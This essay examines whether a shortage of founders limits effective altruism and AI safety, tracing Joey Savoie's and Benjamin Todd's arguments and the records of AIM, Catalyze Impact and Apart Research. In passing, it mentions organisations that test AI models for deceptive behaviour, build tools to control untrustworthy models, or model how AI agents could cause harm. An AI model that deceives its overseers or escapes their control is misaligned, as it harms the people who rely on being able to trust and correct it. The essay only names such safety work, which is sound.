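# Are founders the bottleneck? The entrepreneurship-constraint argument from effective altruism to AI safety

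## What it means to say that founders are the bottleneck

The entrepreneurship constraint is the claim that a field trying to do good lacks, above all, people who can start and lead new organisations. If this is right, one more suitable founder would add more good work now than extra money or employees would.

People have made the claim about two overlapping fields, effective altruism (EA) and AI safety, which share donors, career advisers and discussion forums. EA is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Its members work on global health, animal welfare and reducing catastrophic risks, among other causes. AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes, for instance if humans lose control of AI systems. In both fields, a founder is a person who starts an organisation, whether a charity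 or a company, and leads it through its first years.

Both fields depend on new organisations because much of the work their members want done has no institution to do it. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gave an example from global health in its 2015 article *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. Anyone who set up another charity that met the criteria of the charity evaluator GiveWell would gain access to tens of millions of dollars, and GiveWell had published a list of charities it wished existed. For AI safety, Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, points out that the field can grow only if people found more organisations or enlarge existing ones. lukeprog (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, sees a need for dozens of new projects, including a credible scorecard of AI companies and more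 specialised outside auditors. The writer works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, and was recruiting grantmakers at the time.

Joey Savoie made the best-known case for the entrepreneurship constraint. He co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator that selects would-be founders, matches them with co-founders, and offers training and access to first funding.

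### Short of people or short of money

The argument about founders grew out of an older argument over whether effective altruism lacked people or money. *Constraints on effective altruism*, a reference page on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, explains the difference with two organisations. Each has ten staff and wants to grow. Organisation A has $5 million a year and has spent a year trying to hire without finding anyone suitable. Organisation B has under $1 million a year, which only just covers its costs, and cannot afford to hire the several suitable people who have applied unprompted. Organisation A is more talent constrained, meaning that its work is limited mainly by a lack of skilled labour, while Organisation B is more funding constrained. Most real organisations fall somewhere between the two.

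Another million dollars would do little for A this year, while B could use it to hire staff almost immediately. Economists call an input the binding constraint when more of it would raise output now and more of the other inputs would not. "Bottleneck" and "limiting factor" are looser terms for the same idea.

A and B already exist, though, whereas a shortage of founders concerns organisations that haven't been started. When A fails to hire, observers can see the unfilled vacancy. An organisation that nobody founded has no budget and no vacancy, so observers have to infer the gap from other signs, such as money that funders cannot place or project ideas that nobody takes up. Those signs are ambiguous, because unspent money could also point to a shortage of vetting (judging whether a project and its team deserve support), which a 2019 EA Forum post proposed as the real bottleneck. The Forum's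 reference page lists entrepreneurship and vetting as separate resources, alongside talent and funding.

### The talent-gap debate

In his 2015 article, Todd tried to turn the movement's attention away from money. Effective altruism had begun with the question of how to spend money to do the most good, and its most distinctive career was "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate. Todd argued that people had looked mainly for funding gaps and so had overlooked causes in which money buys little. He defined a cause as constrained by talent of type X if adding a paid worker with that talent would create much more progress than adding the worker's salary in cash. One way to measure this is to ask leaders of a field how much funding they would give up for a good hire. 80,000 Hours had asked four professors of biomedical research this question. The lowest answer for an especially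 good researcher was about £100,000 a year, and two professors gave figures in the millions.

AI safety was one of Todd's examples of a talent-constrained cause. Elon Musk had recently donated $10 million for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which it estimated would cover the remaining high-quality proposals. Other wealthy donors wanted to pay safety researchers but thought there were too few of them. The article mentions founders mostly in passing. Todd wrote that talent-constrained causes tend to need leadership, especially where no fundable organisation exists yet. He also reported a survey of 15 leaders of EA organisations, who expected the community to run short of people able to launch new projects, along with several other kinds of people. 80,000 Hours had a stake in this argument because it is a careers advice charity and has more to offer a movement that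 is short of people.

Some readers then took "talent gap" to mean that any capable person could easily get a job. 80,000 Hours corrected this in November 2018 in *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, which argued that fields usually lack particular kinds of people rather than talent in general. Examples include machine-learning researchers who understand AI safety and operations staff able to run a non-profit of under 50 people. An organisation can also lack both money and people, or neither if it is limited by management capacity or good ideas. On this reading, the entrepreneurship constraint is a claim about one specific kind of person, which makes it more precise than "we need talent".

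According to the 2018 piece, a typical hiring process accepts between 1 and 10 per cent of applicants, so an employer three times as keen to hire as average would still reject at least 70 per cent. A high rejection rate can therefore coexist with a severe shortage, and an incubator's rejection rate alone does not show whether it is short of founders.

Effective altruism's funding had grown greatly by 2021. In July of that year, Todd estimated in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) that donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement. Good Ventures, the foundation that Open Philanthropy advised, accounted for roughly $22.5 billion of this, and the team behind FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange led by Sam Bankman-Fried, for $16.5 billion. The movement had about 7,400 active members and was spending some $420 million a year, around 1 per cent of the committed total. Todd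 called the figures extremely rough and warned that the total could easily be off by $10 billion.

Todd illustrated this surplus with numbers he called semi-made-up. A fund of $50 billion can pay out $1 billion a year indefinitely at a withdrawal rate of 2 per cent. If donors employed 30 per cent of 7,500 members at $100,000 each, they would spend $225 million a year and have $775 million left over. The same calculation for 2015 left $125 million. He thought three kinds of people could put the surplus to use: researchers with ideas for large projects, entrepreneurs and managers to run them, and grantmakers to evaluate them. He wrote that one more entrepreneur or grantmaker could easily unlock millions of dollars in grants.

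A reader of the Forum's copy of *Is effective altruism growing?* replied that the movement should therefore recruit and train far more entrepreneurs. Todd agreed that people able to run big projects, meaning those that spend $100 million or more a year, seemed to be one of its key bottlenecks. He distrusted the word "entrepreneur" because it suggests a Silicon Valley type who tests many things quickly, whereas many EA projects need very good judgement. He was thinking of the kind of person who could found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank. He thought it might be even more pressing to reach twice as many people and find the founders among them. This position is milder than the entrepreneurship constraint, because Todd saw founders as one bottleneck among several, and their scarcity might have been a symptom of the movement's small size.

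### A worked example

To illustrate the strict version of the claim, suppose that in a given year a field has 12 suitable founding teams, seed funding (the money for an organisation's first year or so) for 20 organisations, and enough reviewers to assess 15 teams. Every new organisation needs a team, a grant and a favourable review, so the number that start is the smallest of the three figures, min(12, 20, 15) = 12.

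| Suitable teams | Seed grants available | Teams reviewers can assess | Organisations started | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 | 15 | 12 | Founders |
| 12 | 30 | 15 | 12 | Founders |
| 13 | 20 | 15 | 13 | Founders |
| 18 | 20 | 15 | 15 | Vetting |
| 25 | 20 | 25 | 20 | Funding |

If a field has 12 suitable founding teams, enough reviewers to assess 15, and money for 20 grants, founders are the bottleneck. A thirteenth team would add one organisation, while funding ten more grants would add none. More teams stop helping after the fifteenth, so with 18 teams, three suitable ones would have to wait for review. If the field then found more teams and more reviewers, money would become the limit at 20.

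Real bottlenecks have shifted about as abruptly. In July 2022 GiveWell announced in *An update on GiveWell's funding projections* (GiveWell, 2022) that it no longer expected to have enough money for all the cost-effective opportunities it found. Six months earlier it had held more than it could spend. FTX collapsed that November. Bankman-Fried lost nearly all of his wealth, which had been estimated at $24 billion earlier in the year (Fortune, 2022), and the leaders of his FTX Future Fund resigned, warning grantees that many promised grants would probably go unpaid. More than a third of Todd's $46 billion had depended on FTX. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, Todd (2025) judged that funding for AI safety had not kept pace with the field's growth. By May 2026, in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, he thought that a really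 good new organisation could raise a lot quite quickly. Anyone who calls founders the bottleneck therefore has to say when and in which field. For someone who needs two years to prepare to found an organisation, the constraint that matters is the one two years from now.

The figure of 12 suitable teams also depends on the quality bar, the minimum standard that a founder or project must meet. If 40 teams applied and 12 cleared the bar, a slightly lower bar might have let through 18 and a stricter one eight, with no change in anyone's abilities. Funders move their bars when budgets change. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy announced that it would raise its bar. Todd estimated that in a 2024 grant round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he advised, groups outside the largest donor's remit faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher. When funders lose money and become choosier, fewer teams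 pass, which can look like a shortage of founders to anyone who counts only those teams. But lowering the bar lets in weaker organisations, which may achieve little or do harm.

Nobody knows in advance which of the 40 teams are suitable, but the table assumes that reviewers see only suitable ones. If reviewers have to pick 15 of the 40 applications at random, they will find four or five of the 12 suitable teams on average. One more suitable applicant would then add about a quarter of an organisation, and one more review slightly more than that. Founders are therefore no longer the single binding constraint, although the field has the same 12 suitable teams.

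Another weakness of the formula is that it treats the inputs as fixed and separate, when funding can create some founders. Somebody who would otherwise stay in a salaried research post might start an organisation if a funder guaranteed two years' pay. This seems plausible in AI safety, where Zurek thinks founders take on more risk and responsibility than technical researchers for little extra reward. In a footnote, lukeprog concedes that available founders are another bottleneck, but says grantmakers can also produce more of them by spending longer on the search, and reports that Coefficient Giving has found successful founders outside its usual networks.

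How far money can relieve a talent shortage is less clear. Todd accepted in 2015 that money always converts into talent at some rate, but in a talent-constrained cause the rate is poor. In a later example from 80,000 Hours, an employer with ten equally paid staff raises all salaries by 10 per cent to attract one more person, who therefore costs about double the old salary. Trust is another obstacle. Todd argued in the same year that donors who pay for work they cannot easily monitor want people who share their values, and that once they run out of such people they must either stop funding that work or pay much more to keep incentives aligned. The problem is presumably worse with founders, who have more discretion than employees.

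So in this hypothetical field, a donor with money to spare should not fund a twenty-first seed grant. The donor could instead fund founder training, guaranteed salaries or a search for founders, depending on what each costs per additional suitable team.

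## Savoie's argument and how he revised it

Savoie made the entrepreneurship-constraint argument in a 2018 talk at EA Global London, an effective altruism conference. He used part of the talk to invite applications to Charity Entrepreneurship's (CE's) upcoming incubation programme, which offered seed grants of about $50,000.

### The case in 2018

Savoie started with the money that a charity can redirect. A GiveWell recommendation brings in enough money that a new charity could do a lot of good even if it were only 1 per cent more effective than its donors' alternatives. On $10 million a year, that 1 per cent is worth $100,000. A founder also directs labour, because many people would work for an effective charity but would never start one.

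In a survey of several thousand members of the movement, only a tiny number had thought seriously about founding a charity, almost all of them in global poverty. Savoie inferred from this that a founder's impact is easier to estimate than an employee's. An employee has to judge both how much the organisation achieves and how much of that depends on their job, while a founder need only look at the charity's whole impact if nobody else would have started it. This overstates the founder's impact, because the staff and donors would have done some good elsewhere. It also depends heavily on the assumption that nobody else would have started the charity. If someone else would have had the same idea two years later, the founder has only brought the benefits forward by two years.

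He then looked at what else might be holding new charities back. Funding "probably won't be the major bottleneck", he said, for charities founded on good evidence in a cause that has some. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy wanted new charities, as did Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), GiveWell's counterpart for animal charities. There were also plenty of ideas, with 25 programmes on GiveWell's wish list and 17 on ACE's. "The main thing missing is entrepreneurs," Savoie concluded. He reached this conclusion by ruling out other bottlenecks, but his argument is weaker because he did not consider vetting.

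The talk included two estimates of what the work is worth. The researcher Peter Hurford had assumed, based on Charity Science Health, a vaccination-reminder charity in India that Savoie had co-founded, that a new charity has an 85 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 15 per cent chance of a GiveWell recommendation. On that basis, the average staff member, founder or not, was worth $400,000 in donations to highly effective charities. CE's own, more pessimistic model allowed for the chance that a new team would not get as far as Charity Science Health had, and produced an estimate of $200,000. This estimate appears to be for a person who sets out to found a charity. Savoie did not give the probabilities behind it.

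Hurford's $400,000 estimate comes entirely from the 15 per cent of cases that succeed, so each success must be worth about $2.7 million per staff member. With a 5 per cent chance of success, the estimate would have been about $130,000. Neither estimate measures scarcity, because a job can be worth $400,000 to the world even if a hundred equally good people apply for it, in which case one more candidate adds almost nothing.

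### Founders as the strongest predictor

Five years later, Savoie had cohorts of graduates to compare. He described what he had learned in *Tips for people considering starting new incubators*, a Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) post of 19 May 2023 that warned against copying CE too lightly. In CE's data, founders were consistently the strongest predictor of how well a charity would do.

His explanation was that a charity involves hundreds of choices, and a few wrong ones can ruin it. A good team with a good idea will still fall short if it launches in the wrong place. Suppose a charity has to get ten key decisions right. A founder who gets each one right 95 per cent of the time will succeed in about 60 per cent of attempts, and a founder who manages 85 per cent will succeed in about 20 per cent. Savoie's example was Fortify Health, which adds nutrients to flour in India. Early on, its founders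 could have switched to a less cost-effective programme with government backing and more secure funding. They stayed with flour and later won early-stage support from GiveWell.

This does not mean that founders matter more than ideas in general. CE's researchers choose the ideas before the founders arrive, so few teams in the data failed because their idea was hopeless.

In a comment under the post, Savoie put the correlation between CE's vetting and charities' outcomes two years later at about 0.7. If he meant an ordinary linear correlation, the vetting would account for about half of the variation in outcomes (0.7² = 0.49), which would be impressive. But he did not give the sample size or say how CE measured outcomes. CE had launched only about five charities a year in 2021 and 2022, and with 20 charities the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from roughly 0.37 to 0.87. If CE's own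 staff rated the charities, they may have favoured founders they had liked from the start. If the measure was money raised, CE's endorsement may have helped to raise it.

CE also sees results only for the people it accepts. Their scores cover a narrow range, which usually weakens a correlation, so the scores might predict results even better across all applicants. Or CE might be turning away good founders whose strengths its tests miss. CE would have to follow up the people it rejected to find out.

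Good founders aren't necessarily scarce just because founders strongly affect a charity's success, although people often merge the two claims. The correlation among accepted founders could be 0.7 whether CE had turned away nobody of their quality or several hundred such people. Savoie's evidence for scarcity was weaker. He guessed that under 5 per cent of people are suited to founding a non-profit, against perhaps 20 per cent for policy work or for-profit founding. In 2018 he had told his audience that "a lot of people can do it". Five per cent of the roughly 7,400 active members that Todd counted in 2021 would be 370 people, and CE was training about 30 founders a year. Savoie's guess therefore implies a shortage only if most of those 370 are unwilling or already busy with something as valuable.

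A better argument for scarcity comes from Savoie's claim that going from 30 founders to 50 might raise CE's impact to only 120 per cent of its current level. If the first 30 have a combined impact of 100, the 20 newcomers add 20, or 1 each. Savoie assumed, generously in his view, that the newcomers would be as good as the weaker founders CE already accepted. The top 20 per cent of the first 30 is six people, so the other 24 contribute 24 in total and the top six contribute the remaining 76, or nearly 13 each. In the same passage he also refers to a top ten, who on the same reasoning would contribute 8 each.

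On these numbers, two more founders like the top six would add more than 20 ordinary founders would. A reader suggested that CE look for more such people, and Savoie replied that this was already a top priority, especially outside effective altruism.

The calculation works only if CE can recognise the top six in advance. In any group of 30, six people will end up in the top fifth, even if only by luck. If luck alone decided which six, 20 more founders would bring about four more big successes, and total impact would rise to about 167. Savoie said that CE's vetting had predicted the top group fairly accurately, so the claim rests on the same unpublished data as the 0.7.

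### Money for years two to five

Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) ranked founders second on its 2023 list of bottlenecks, behind mid-stage funding. Savoie estimated that a typical charity might need $150,000 in its first year, $250,000 in its second and $400,000 in its third, and about $2 million in total for years two to five. By then, CE was launching about ten charities a year. If they all survived, donors would need to provide $1.5 million a year in seed funding and eventually $20 million a year in mid-stage funding.

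Savoie believed that much the same donors pay for both stages, and that they cover the seed stage easily because the sums are small. Larger funders arrive later. GiveWell, for instance, would not name an organisation a top charity if it could absorb only $1 million a year. In mental health, CE had promising ideas, a solid pool of would-be founders and probably enough seed money, but little confidence that later funding would follow. In response, it helped launch a group of mental health funders. So even in 2023, founders were not the main limit in every cause.

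Savoie went further in March 2024. In *The current limiting factor for new charities*, written on behalf of CE's parent organisation, which took the name Ambitious Impact (AIM) that year, he argued that the limit had moved from founders to early and mid-stage funding. People had been the limiting factor fairly consistently for four or five years. But the programme had grown from about five charities a year to eight in 2023, and he expected 10 to 12 in 2024, without lowering its standards. More and stronger applicants were applying, a trend he called "not highly reliable". Meanwhile, funding had become scarcer. FTX had mostly funded causes outside AIM's field, but its collapse left other organisations with funding gaps and made the whole pool of donors smaller and more fragile.

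When asked why applications had improved, Savoie cited AIM's growing reputation, the delayed effect of earlier outreach, and more recruiting outside effective altruism. If he was right, effort can increase the supply of founders over a few years, so the earlier shortage seems less likely to reflect a fixed limit on talent.

In October 2024 a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked whether a lack of money was now stopping founders above AIM's quality bar from starting charities. Savoie "wouldn't say" it had literally come to that, but in practice AIM's staff had moved from outreach and research towards building up mid-stage funding. He thought AIM had also become more likely to discourage experiments and less promising founders, such as people without a co-founder.

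In the same reply he estimated what a founder was worth. AIM might spend $150,000 getting a charity started and provide another $150,000 in seed funding. The charity might then need $300,000 a year for three more years, leaving a gap of $900,000. He suggested that about $1 million a year in donations to AIM's charities or others at the middle stage would be worth as much as one additional founder, but he did not show how he got from a three-year total of $900,000 to a yearly sum of $1 million. He thought the figure might be half as large for animal welfare and mental health, double for global health and four times as large for organisations that serve the effective altruism movement. He also thought a founder in the top third would be worth twice the average.

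These answers don't fit well with the claim that money had become the limit. If money were strictly the binding constraint, approved founders would be waiting for it, and one more founder would add nothing. But Savoie valued an extra founder at $1 million a year and told Grilo that AIM would not fill an empty place with the next person down the list. The most natural reading is that expected funding helped determine how selective AIM was, while the supply of founders who met its standard still determined how many places it filled. On that reading, the 2024 revision was mainly about where AIM's next hour of work would do the most good.

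Savoie's valuation has also changed. In September 2025, a reader asked in *AMA with Ambitious Impact's Co-founder & CEO Joey Savoie* how much a person would have to donate each year before they should keep donating rather than apply to CE. Savoie answered that the choice becomes unclear at $200,000 to $500,000. An applicant may not get in, which could explain some of the drop from $1 million.

### Absorbency

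At EA Global London in 2024, Savoie presented AIM's strategy using what he called absorbency, the number of people who can realistically enter a career path and succeed in it. A path's total impact is its impact per person multiplied by its absorbency. Founding a charity has high impact per person but low absorbency. AIM received thousands of applications from talented people but could not start thousands of charities.

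He compared charity founding with "founding to give", which means starting a company to donate the proceeds. For illustration, he assumed that founding to give had an impact of $50,000 per person and room for 500 people, for a total of $25 million. Charity founding, at Hurford's figure of $400,000 per person, would need about 63 people to match that.

Savoie gave three reasons why the movement can absorb so few charity founders: limited funding, a shortage of other kinds of talent, and too few cost-effective ideas that suit a new organisation. In 2018, he had described both money and ideas as available. A field constrained by entrepreneurship may therefore badly need ten more founders but be unable to absorb a further hundred.

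AIM tested the alternative with a programme called Founding to Give. According to *Update: AIM's Founding to Give Program* (2026), AIM chose 38 founders from over 3,000 applications across two cohorts, and they started 24 companies. AIM was pleasantly surprised by the quality of the applicants, but closed the programme in June 2026 to concentrate on non-profits. The programme produced far fewer than 500 founders, although AIM thinks a purpose-built version could launch hundreds of companies a year.

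### Too few founders for animals

By September 2025 Savoie was stressing talent again. He said most people get the balance between talent and funding "fully backwards", and that charities worry far too much about funding and far too little about talent. He seems to have meant staff as well as founders, so this was not quite a return to his 2018 position.

Later that month AIM's director of recruitment, Ben Williamson, reported a shortage of animal welfare founders. In *Charity Entrepreneurship is bottlenecked by a lack of great animal founders*, he wrote that the previous animal welfare round had produced one new charity, where AIM had hoped for three. Savoie's 2024 talk had used factory farming as an example of a cause limited by money.

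AIM had accepted too few people interested in animals, which also made it harder to form teams, since four people can make only six different pairs, while six people can make 15. Two of the animal-focused participants founded nothing. Two ideas from 2024 were still waiting for founders, and AIM now had four ideas to offer. Williamson attributed the shortage to the movement being small and young, with few organisations where people can gain experience. He added that if someone turned down an offer, AIM would more likely run a smaller cohort than give the place to someone else. This is the best evidence in the debate for Savoie's counterfactual step, though it comes from a recruiter trying to persuade people to apply.

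One commenter, a self-described serial social entrepreneur, thought AIM had created the problem itself. AIM had missed its target while rejecting so many applicants, which the commenter took as a sign that it trusted its criteria too much. The commenter said AIM should fill every place, because one excellent founder among five doubtful candidates would justify the risk, much as a record label signs many bands to get a few hits. AIM should also, in the commenter's view, look for older and more experienced people and let founders bring their own ideas.

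Another commenter replied that much of the money behind AIM's charities would otherwise have gone to charities that GiveWell or ACE recommends. A record label should sign any band with a positive expected return, but a new charity has to do more good than whatever its donors would have funded instead. Savoie's figures are $300,000 to launch a charity and $900,000 to keep it going. If one charity in three succeeds and the failures achieve nothing, each success has to do as much good as $3.6 million given to the established charities. If a lower bar cuts the success rate to one in five, that rises to $6 million. The commenter estimated, with low confidence, that AIM was only slightly more cost-effective than the alternatives, so even a small drop in quality could make the extra charities a net loss.

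I find no flaw in that reply's reasoning, but it depends on the assumption that the applicants just below AIM's bar really are worse.

 

Williamson believed AIM's selection errors were fairly small but gave no figures. AIM could check this by admitting a few borderline applicants at random, or by tracking rejected applicants who start charities anyway.

Savoie's success rates offer some support for being selective. He said about a third of CE's charities become leaders in their field, compared with something like one in ten of those started by other founders in the movement. He credited better co-founders, better-researched ideas and reputation. Some funders he knew were more enthusiastic about AIM charities than about identical ones from elsewhere, and he thought talented job-seekers were too. He did not define a field leader. If the definition includes size or funding, AIM's reputation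 accounts for part of the gap.

### AIM's position in 2026

Savoie stepped down as chief executive at the end of 2025, and AIM appointed Samantha Kagel in his place from 1 December, so the 2026 statements are AIM's rather than his. In May 2026, AIM announced its first incubation round solely for animal charities, planned for early 2027. AIM's *Why now might be the best time ever to start an animal charity* attributes the earlier rate of two to four animal charities a year mostly to shortages of top talent and mid-stage funding, and reports that both shortages were easing. A recent cohort had drawn an unusually high number of top applicants interested in animals, and the EA Animal Welfare Fund, a major grantmaker, had received more money in six months than in the previous six years. AIM still called the animal movement talent-constrained.

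AIM was more specific in August, writing in *AIM's new approach to incubating for the animals* (2026) that the binding constraint on the movement's growth is often senior judgement and management capacity, not money. That description fits experienced managers at least as well as founders. AIM will also now give most founders a problem and three funded months to explore it, instead of a finished plan, because it suspected that many strong entrepreneurs had stayed away from a programme that handed them the solution.

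AIM also acknowledged that its norms on stipends and founders' salaries had made the path difficult for people with higher financial needs, and promised to accommodate reasonable requests for more. Applications for the animal round closed in September 2026, and the programme starts in February 2027. Years earlier, when he ran Charity Science, Savoie had resisted the idea that low pay was limiting the supply of candidates. In *Talent gaps from the perspective of a talent limited organization*, he reported that salaries between $10,000 and $50,000 had made no difference to the supply of the people he wanted. When commenters pressed him, he explained that he had generally advertised jobs without stating a salary and asked candidates late in the process what they would need. People who assumed the pay would be too low had probably never applied.

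## How the argument was carried over to AI safety

In AI safety, the argument began with researchers who could not find jobs. In May 2023, Marius Hobbhahn launched Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Later that year he argued that AI safety needed more organisations because the existing ones were turning away people the field could use. Apollo was still hiring, and he thought its applicants alone could staff a handful of new organisations. He guessed that the field had between 2 and 20 times as many suitable people as places for them. The lower figure counts people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the higher one includes those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He admitted that he had no solid method for either figure, and that he was biased because he had just founded an organisation.

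Hobbhahn also argued that the field had to grow quickly. He estimated that 100 to 500 people worked full-time on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The Manhattan Project had involved about 130,000 people and the Apollo programme 400,000. If alignment was about as hard as those projects, and transformative AI would arrive around 2040, the field had to grow tenfold every five years. Hobbhahn expected transformative AI sooner, so he preferred tenfold growth every two years, or more than threefold a year. He thought a handful of existing organisations could manage tenfold growth in about four years, but probably not in two. His case for new organisations is therefore much stronger for people who expect advanced AI soon.

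None of this establishes that founders are scarce. Hobbhahn suggested several reasons why the field had so few organisations. Funding had become scarce after FTX collapsed, and funders had seen few good opportunities and were cautious after some earlier bets. People with both the business skills to build an organisation and the technical talent to steer its research might also be rare. He suspected that funders were waiting for good proposals while would-be founders were waiting for funders. He came closest to the entrepreneurship constraint when he described people who would gladly join a new organisation if somebody else committed to starting it. But he proposed funding as the remedy, with a "starter package" of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year, for groups of up to five.

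Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that Apollo has since grown from eight people to around forty. Apollo needed a founder to get started, but roughly four-fifths of its jobs came from later growth.

### Catalyze Impact changes its diagnosis

Catalyze Impact set out to do for AI safety what Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) had done for charities. Alexandra Bos, who initiated it, had ranked in about the top 3 per cent of more than 1,000 applicants to CE the year before. In an early announcement, Catalyze Impact cited CE's programme as its model and named the same bottleneck as Hobbhahn: too few AI safety organisations.

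Catalyze Impact gave its reasons in a late 2023 funding application on Manifund, a site where people raise money for charitable projects. It wrote that there seemed to be too few research jobs, so talented people ended up working alone or outside the field. It said that senior people with a mortgage and a family could not live on short grants for independent research, and that existing organisations were growing too slowly to help, often because growth is hard and sometimes because it would be a mistake.

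In its 2023 application, Catalyze was more worried about money and research ideas than about entrepreneurs. It thought it unlikely that fewer than seven suitable entrepreneurs would join, but gave a medium likelihood to finding fewer than seven researchers with a promising proposal and to raising too little money for an ambitious programme.

One of Catalyze's backers was Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a programme that trains newcomers under experienced AI safety researchers. He settled on a grant of $15,000, enough to fund Catalyze for three months. He said that many MATS participants wanted to start organisations, but most had no business experience and knew few possible co-founders. He also worried that there might be too little high-level research talent for many new organisations to be viable right away. This concern is hard to reconcile with Hobbhahn's view that the field is full of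 unused talent. Kidd disclosed that he was an unpaid adviser to Catalyze and that funders might judge MATS partly by what its alumni founded.

The worry about money was justified. Catalyze had asked for $635,000 and said it would try a reduced programme if it raised at least $260,000. By mid-2024 it had raised about $130,000, and it went ahead with an adjusted version of the programme.

By September 2025, Catalyze Impact's diagnosis had changed. "While funding exists", it wrote, "not enough talented founders" were building the organisations that AI safety urgently needed. This appeared in an advertisement for two jobs, one of which was to find and select founders. Catalyze did not explain in the advertisement what had changed since 2023. It may well have learned something from interviewing applicants, but it published no count of good teams it could not find or of seed grants that went unclaimed.

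The claim that "funding exists" also needs some qualification, because Catalyze had been assembling that funding. Before its first cohort finished, it was looking for donors able to give at least $15,000 a year and investors able to put in at least $20,000. Its notice, *AI safety seed funding network*, suggested that $50,000 to $300,000 could launch an organisation. It was still unclear whether anyone would fund the years after this seed stage, which Savoie had by then identified as the harder problem for charities.

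### What became of the pilot

The pilot programme ran from November 2024 to February 2025. It drew over 200 applicants and produced a list of 11 organisations. Participants estimated that it had sped up their founding by about 11 months on average. They had just finished the programme and had to guess how long founding would have taken without it, so the figure is better evidence that they liked the programme than that it saved them 11 months.

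Catalyze Impact listed only one founder for at least seven of the 11 projects, although finding a co-founder was a large part of what the programme offered. Some projects had started earlier. TamperSec, which is developing a tamper-detecting enclosure for AI hardware, had been working full-time since September 2024 with support from three other organisations. Two of the listed solo founders, Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau, were both trying to automate safety research and teamed up as Coordinal Research.

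Catalyze later named three organisations as promising and reported how much each had raised from Catalyze's donors. Luthien, which builds tools for controlling untrustworthy AI models, had raised nearly $190,000. Coordinal had raised $110,000, and Wiser Human, which models how AI agents could cause harm, had raised $15,000. The total was about $315,000 a few months after the programme. The 2023 application had set a target of at least 30 per cent of organisations raising more than $1 million each within a year, which means four in a group of 11. That target was for a larger and more expensive programme than the one Catalyze could afford.

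By 2026 two of those three had changed course. Mehta and Thibodeau parted in October 2025. Mehta carried on, first with another co-founder and then alone, and asked Coefficient Giving for $1 million to build capacity for automated research replication. The funder declined in April 2026, citing too little research experience. Mehta, by then exhausted, had already decided not to continue without funding. Luthien was still listed to pitch at a start-up event in April 2026, but its founder, Jai Dhyani, now runs a new project called Separatrix and describes Luthien as earlier work. Donors on Manifund have given Separatrix about $205,000. TamperSec seems to have done better, since Kidd counted it among the safety start-ups that raised venture capital in 2025.

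The end of Coordinal can support either side of the debate. Coordinal had a founder with a plan, a working prototype and no money, which looks like a funding constraint. But the funder said it objected to the founder's experience, which a believer in the entrepreneurship constraint would see as a sign that *suitable* founders are scarce. Mehta concluded that small grants can do harm by keeping a project going without enough money to do the work.

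Catalyze has no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of this would have happened anyway. Tracking the applicants it narrowly rejected would help show whether incubation works, but not whether founders are scarcer than money. Testing the latter would require comparing what an extra $300,000 achieves when spent on finding founders with what it achieves as grants to teams already waiting for funding.

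### Apart Research and the case for companies

Apart Research, which runs weekend research competitions to find new AI safety talent, is sometimes grouped with these advocates, but it has made a different argument. In 2024 it held a competition for ideas that could become AI safety companies. It attracted 101 sign-ups and 11 final entries, two of which the entrants kept private, possibly to build companies on them. Apart Research set three conditions for a company to be helpful:

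- its profit incentive must be completely aligned with improving AI safety;
- it must have the technical depth to influence how people deploy advanced AI;
- it must not try to compete with the leading AI developers.

The profit condition is very hard to meet, because customers will pay to stop an AI agent leaking their data long before they pay to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people. Mehta, who went through a start-up accelerator with other AI safety founders, found that most of the safety work investors would fund was security software. A large supply of able founders would not change what investors will fund.

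Apart was "cautiously optimistic" about companies, but it did not call founders the main bottleneck in that post or in its late-2025 appeal for donations. In the appeal, it said that money limited its own work, since it had more qualified applicants than it could support, and it listed two alumni who had founded organisations. Elsewhere, Apart's co-founder Esben Kran mainly argued that AI safety makes too little use of commercial markets. He has an interest in this view, because he now co-runs Seldon Lab, an accelerator that invests in AI security start-ups. Seldon Lab says its first batch of companies has raised more than $10 million, far more than Catalyze reported for the organisations it showcased.

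### Kidd's case that the field undervalues founders

Kidd made the argument for AI safety most fully in *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025). He described the post as "a lot of hot takes" with less evidence than he would like, and noted that he is a founder himself.

Kidd's explanation is mostly about status and incentives. Researchers have more prestige in AI safety than people who build organisations, and often better pay and better access to advisers, so an able newcomer has good reasons to choose research. He observes that even the founders who win attention tend to do research too. Temperament also matters, because the people most worried about AI catastrophes tend to be sceptical, cautious and fond of theory, while founding a company requires courting investors and releasing unfinished products. Kidd also blames funders, who have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth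 of young organisations.

Kidd's view differs from Savoie's view that few people are suited to founding a non-profit. If Kidd is right, many potential founders already work in the field in other roles, and better pay or more recognition would lead some of them to start organisations. He therefore recommends more podcast interviews with founders, career guides that treat founding as a standard path, and calls for proposals aimed at new organisations.

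Kidd cites growth rates from MATS to show that the field cannot absorb the people who want to join it. Applications from would-be mentors were growing 2.2-fold a year and those from would-be fellows 1.8-fold, while the number of working researchers was growing only 1.25-fold. His first version gave 1.5 for mentors. He wants the field to grow 10- to 100-fold in eight years. The table shows what each rate would lead to if it continued for eight years.

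| Annual growth | Growth over eight years | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25-fold | 6-fold | Researchers at work |
| 1.33-fold | 10-fold | Kidd's lower goal |
| 1.78-fold | 100-fold | Kidd's upper goal |
| 1.8-fold | 110-fold | Applications from fellows |
| 2.2-fold | 550-fold | Applications from mentors |

To meet the lower goal, the field would only have to grow by 33 per cent a year instead of 25. To meet the upper goal, the number of working researchers would have to grow almost as fast as fellowship applications do now. But applications are a poor measure of available talent, because the same person can apply several times and a better-known programme attracts more weak applications as well as more good ones.

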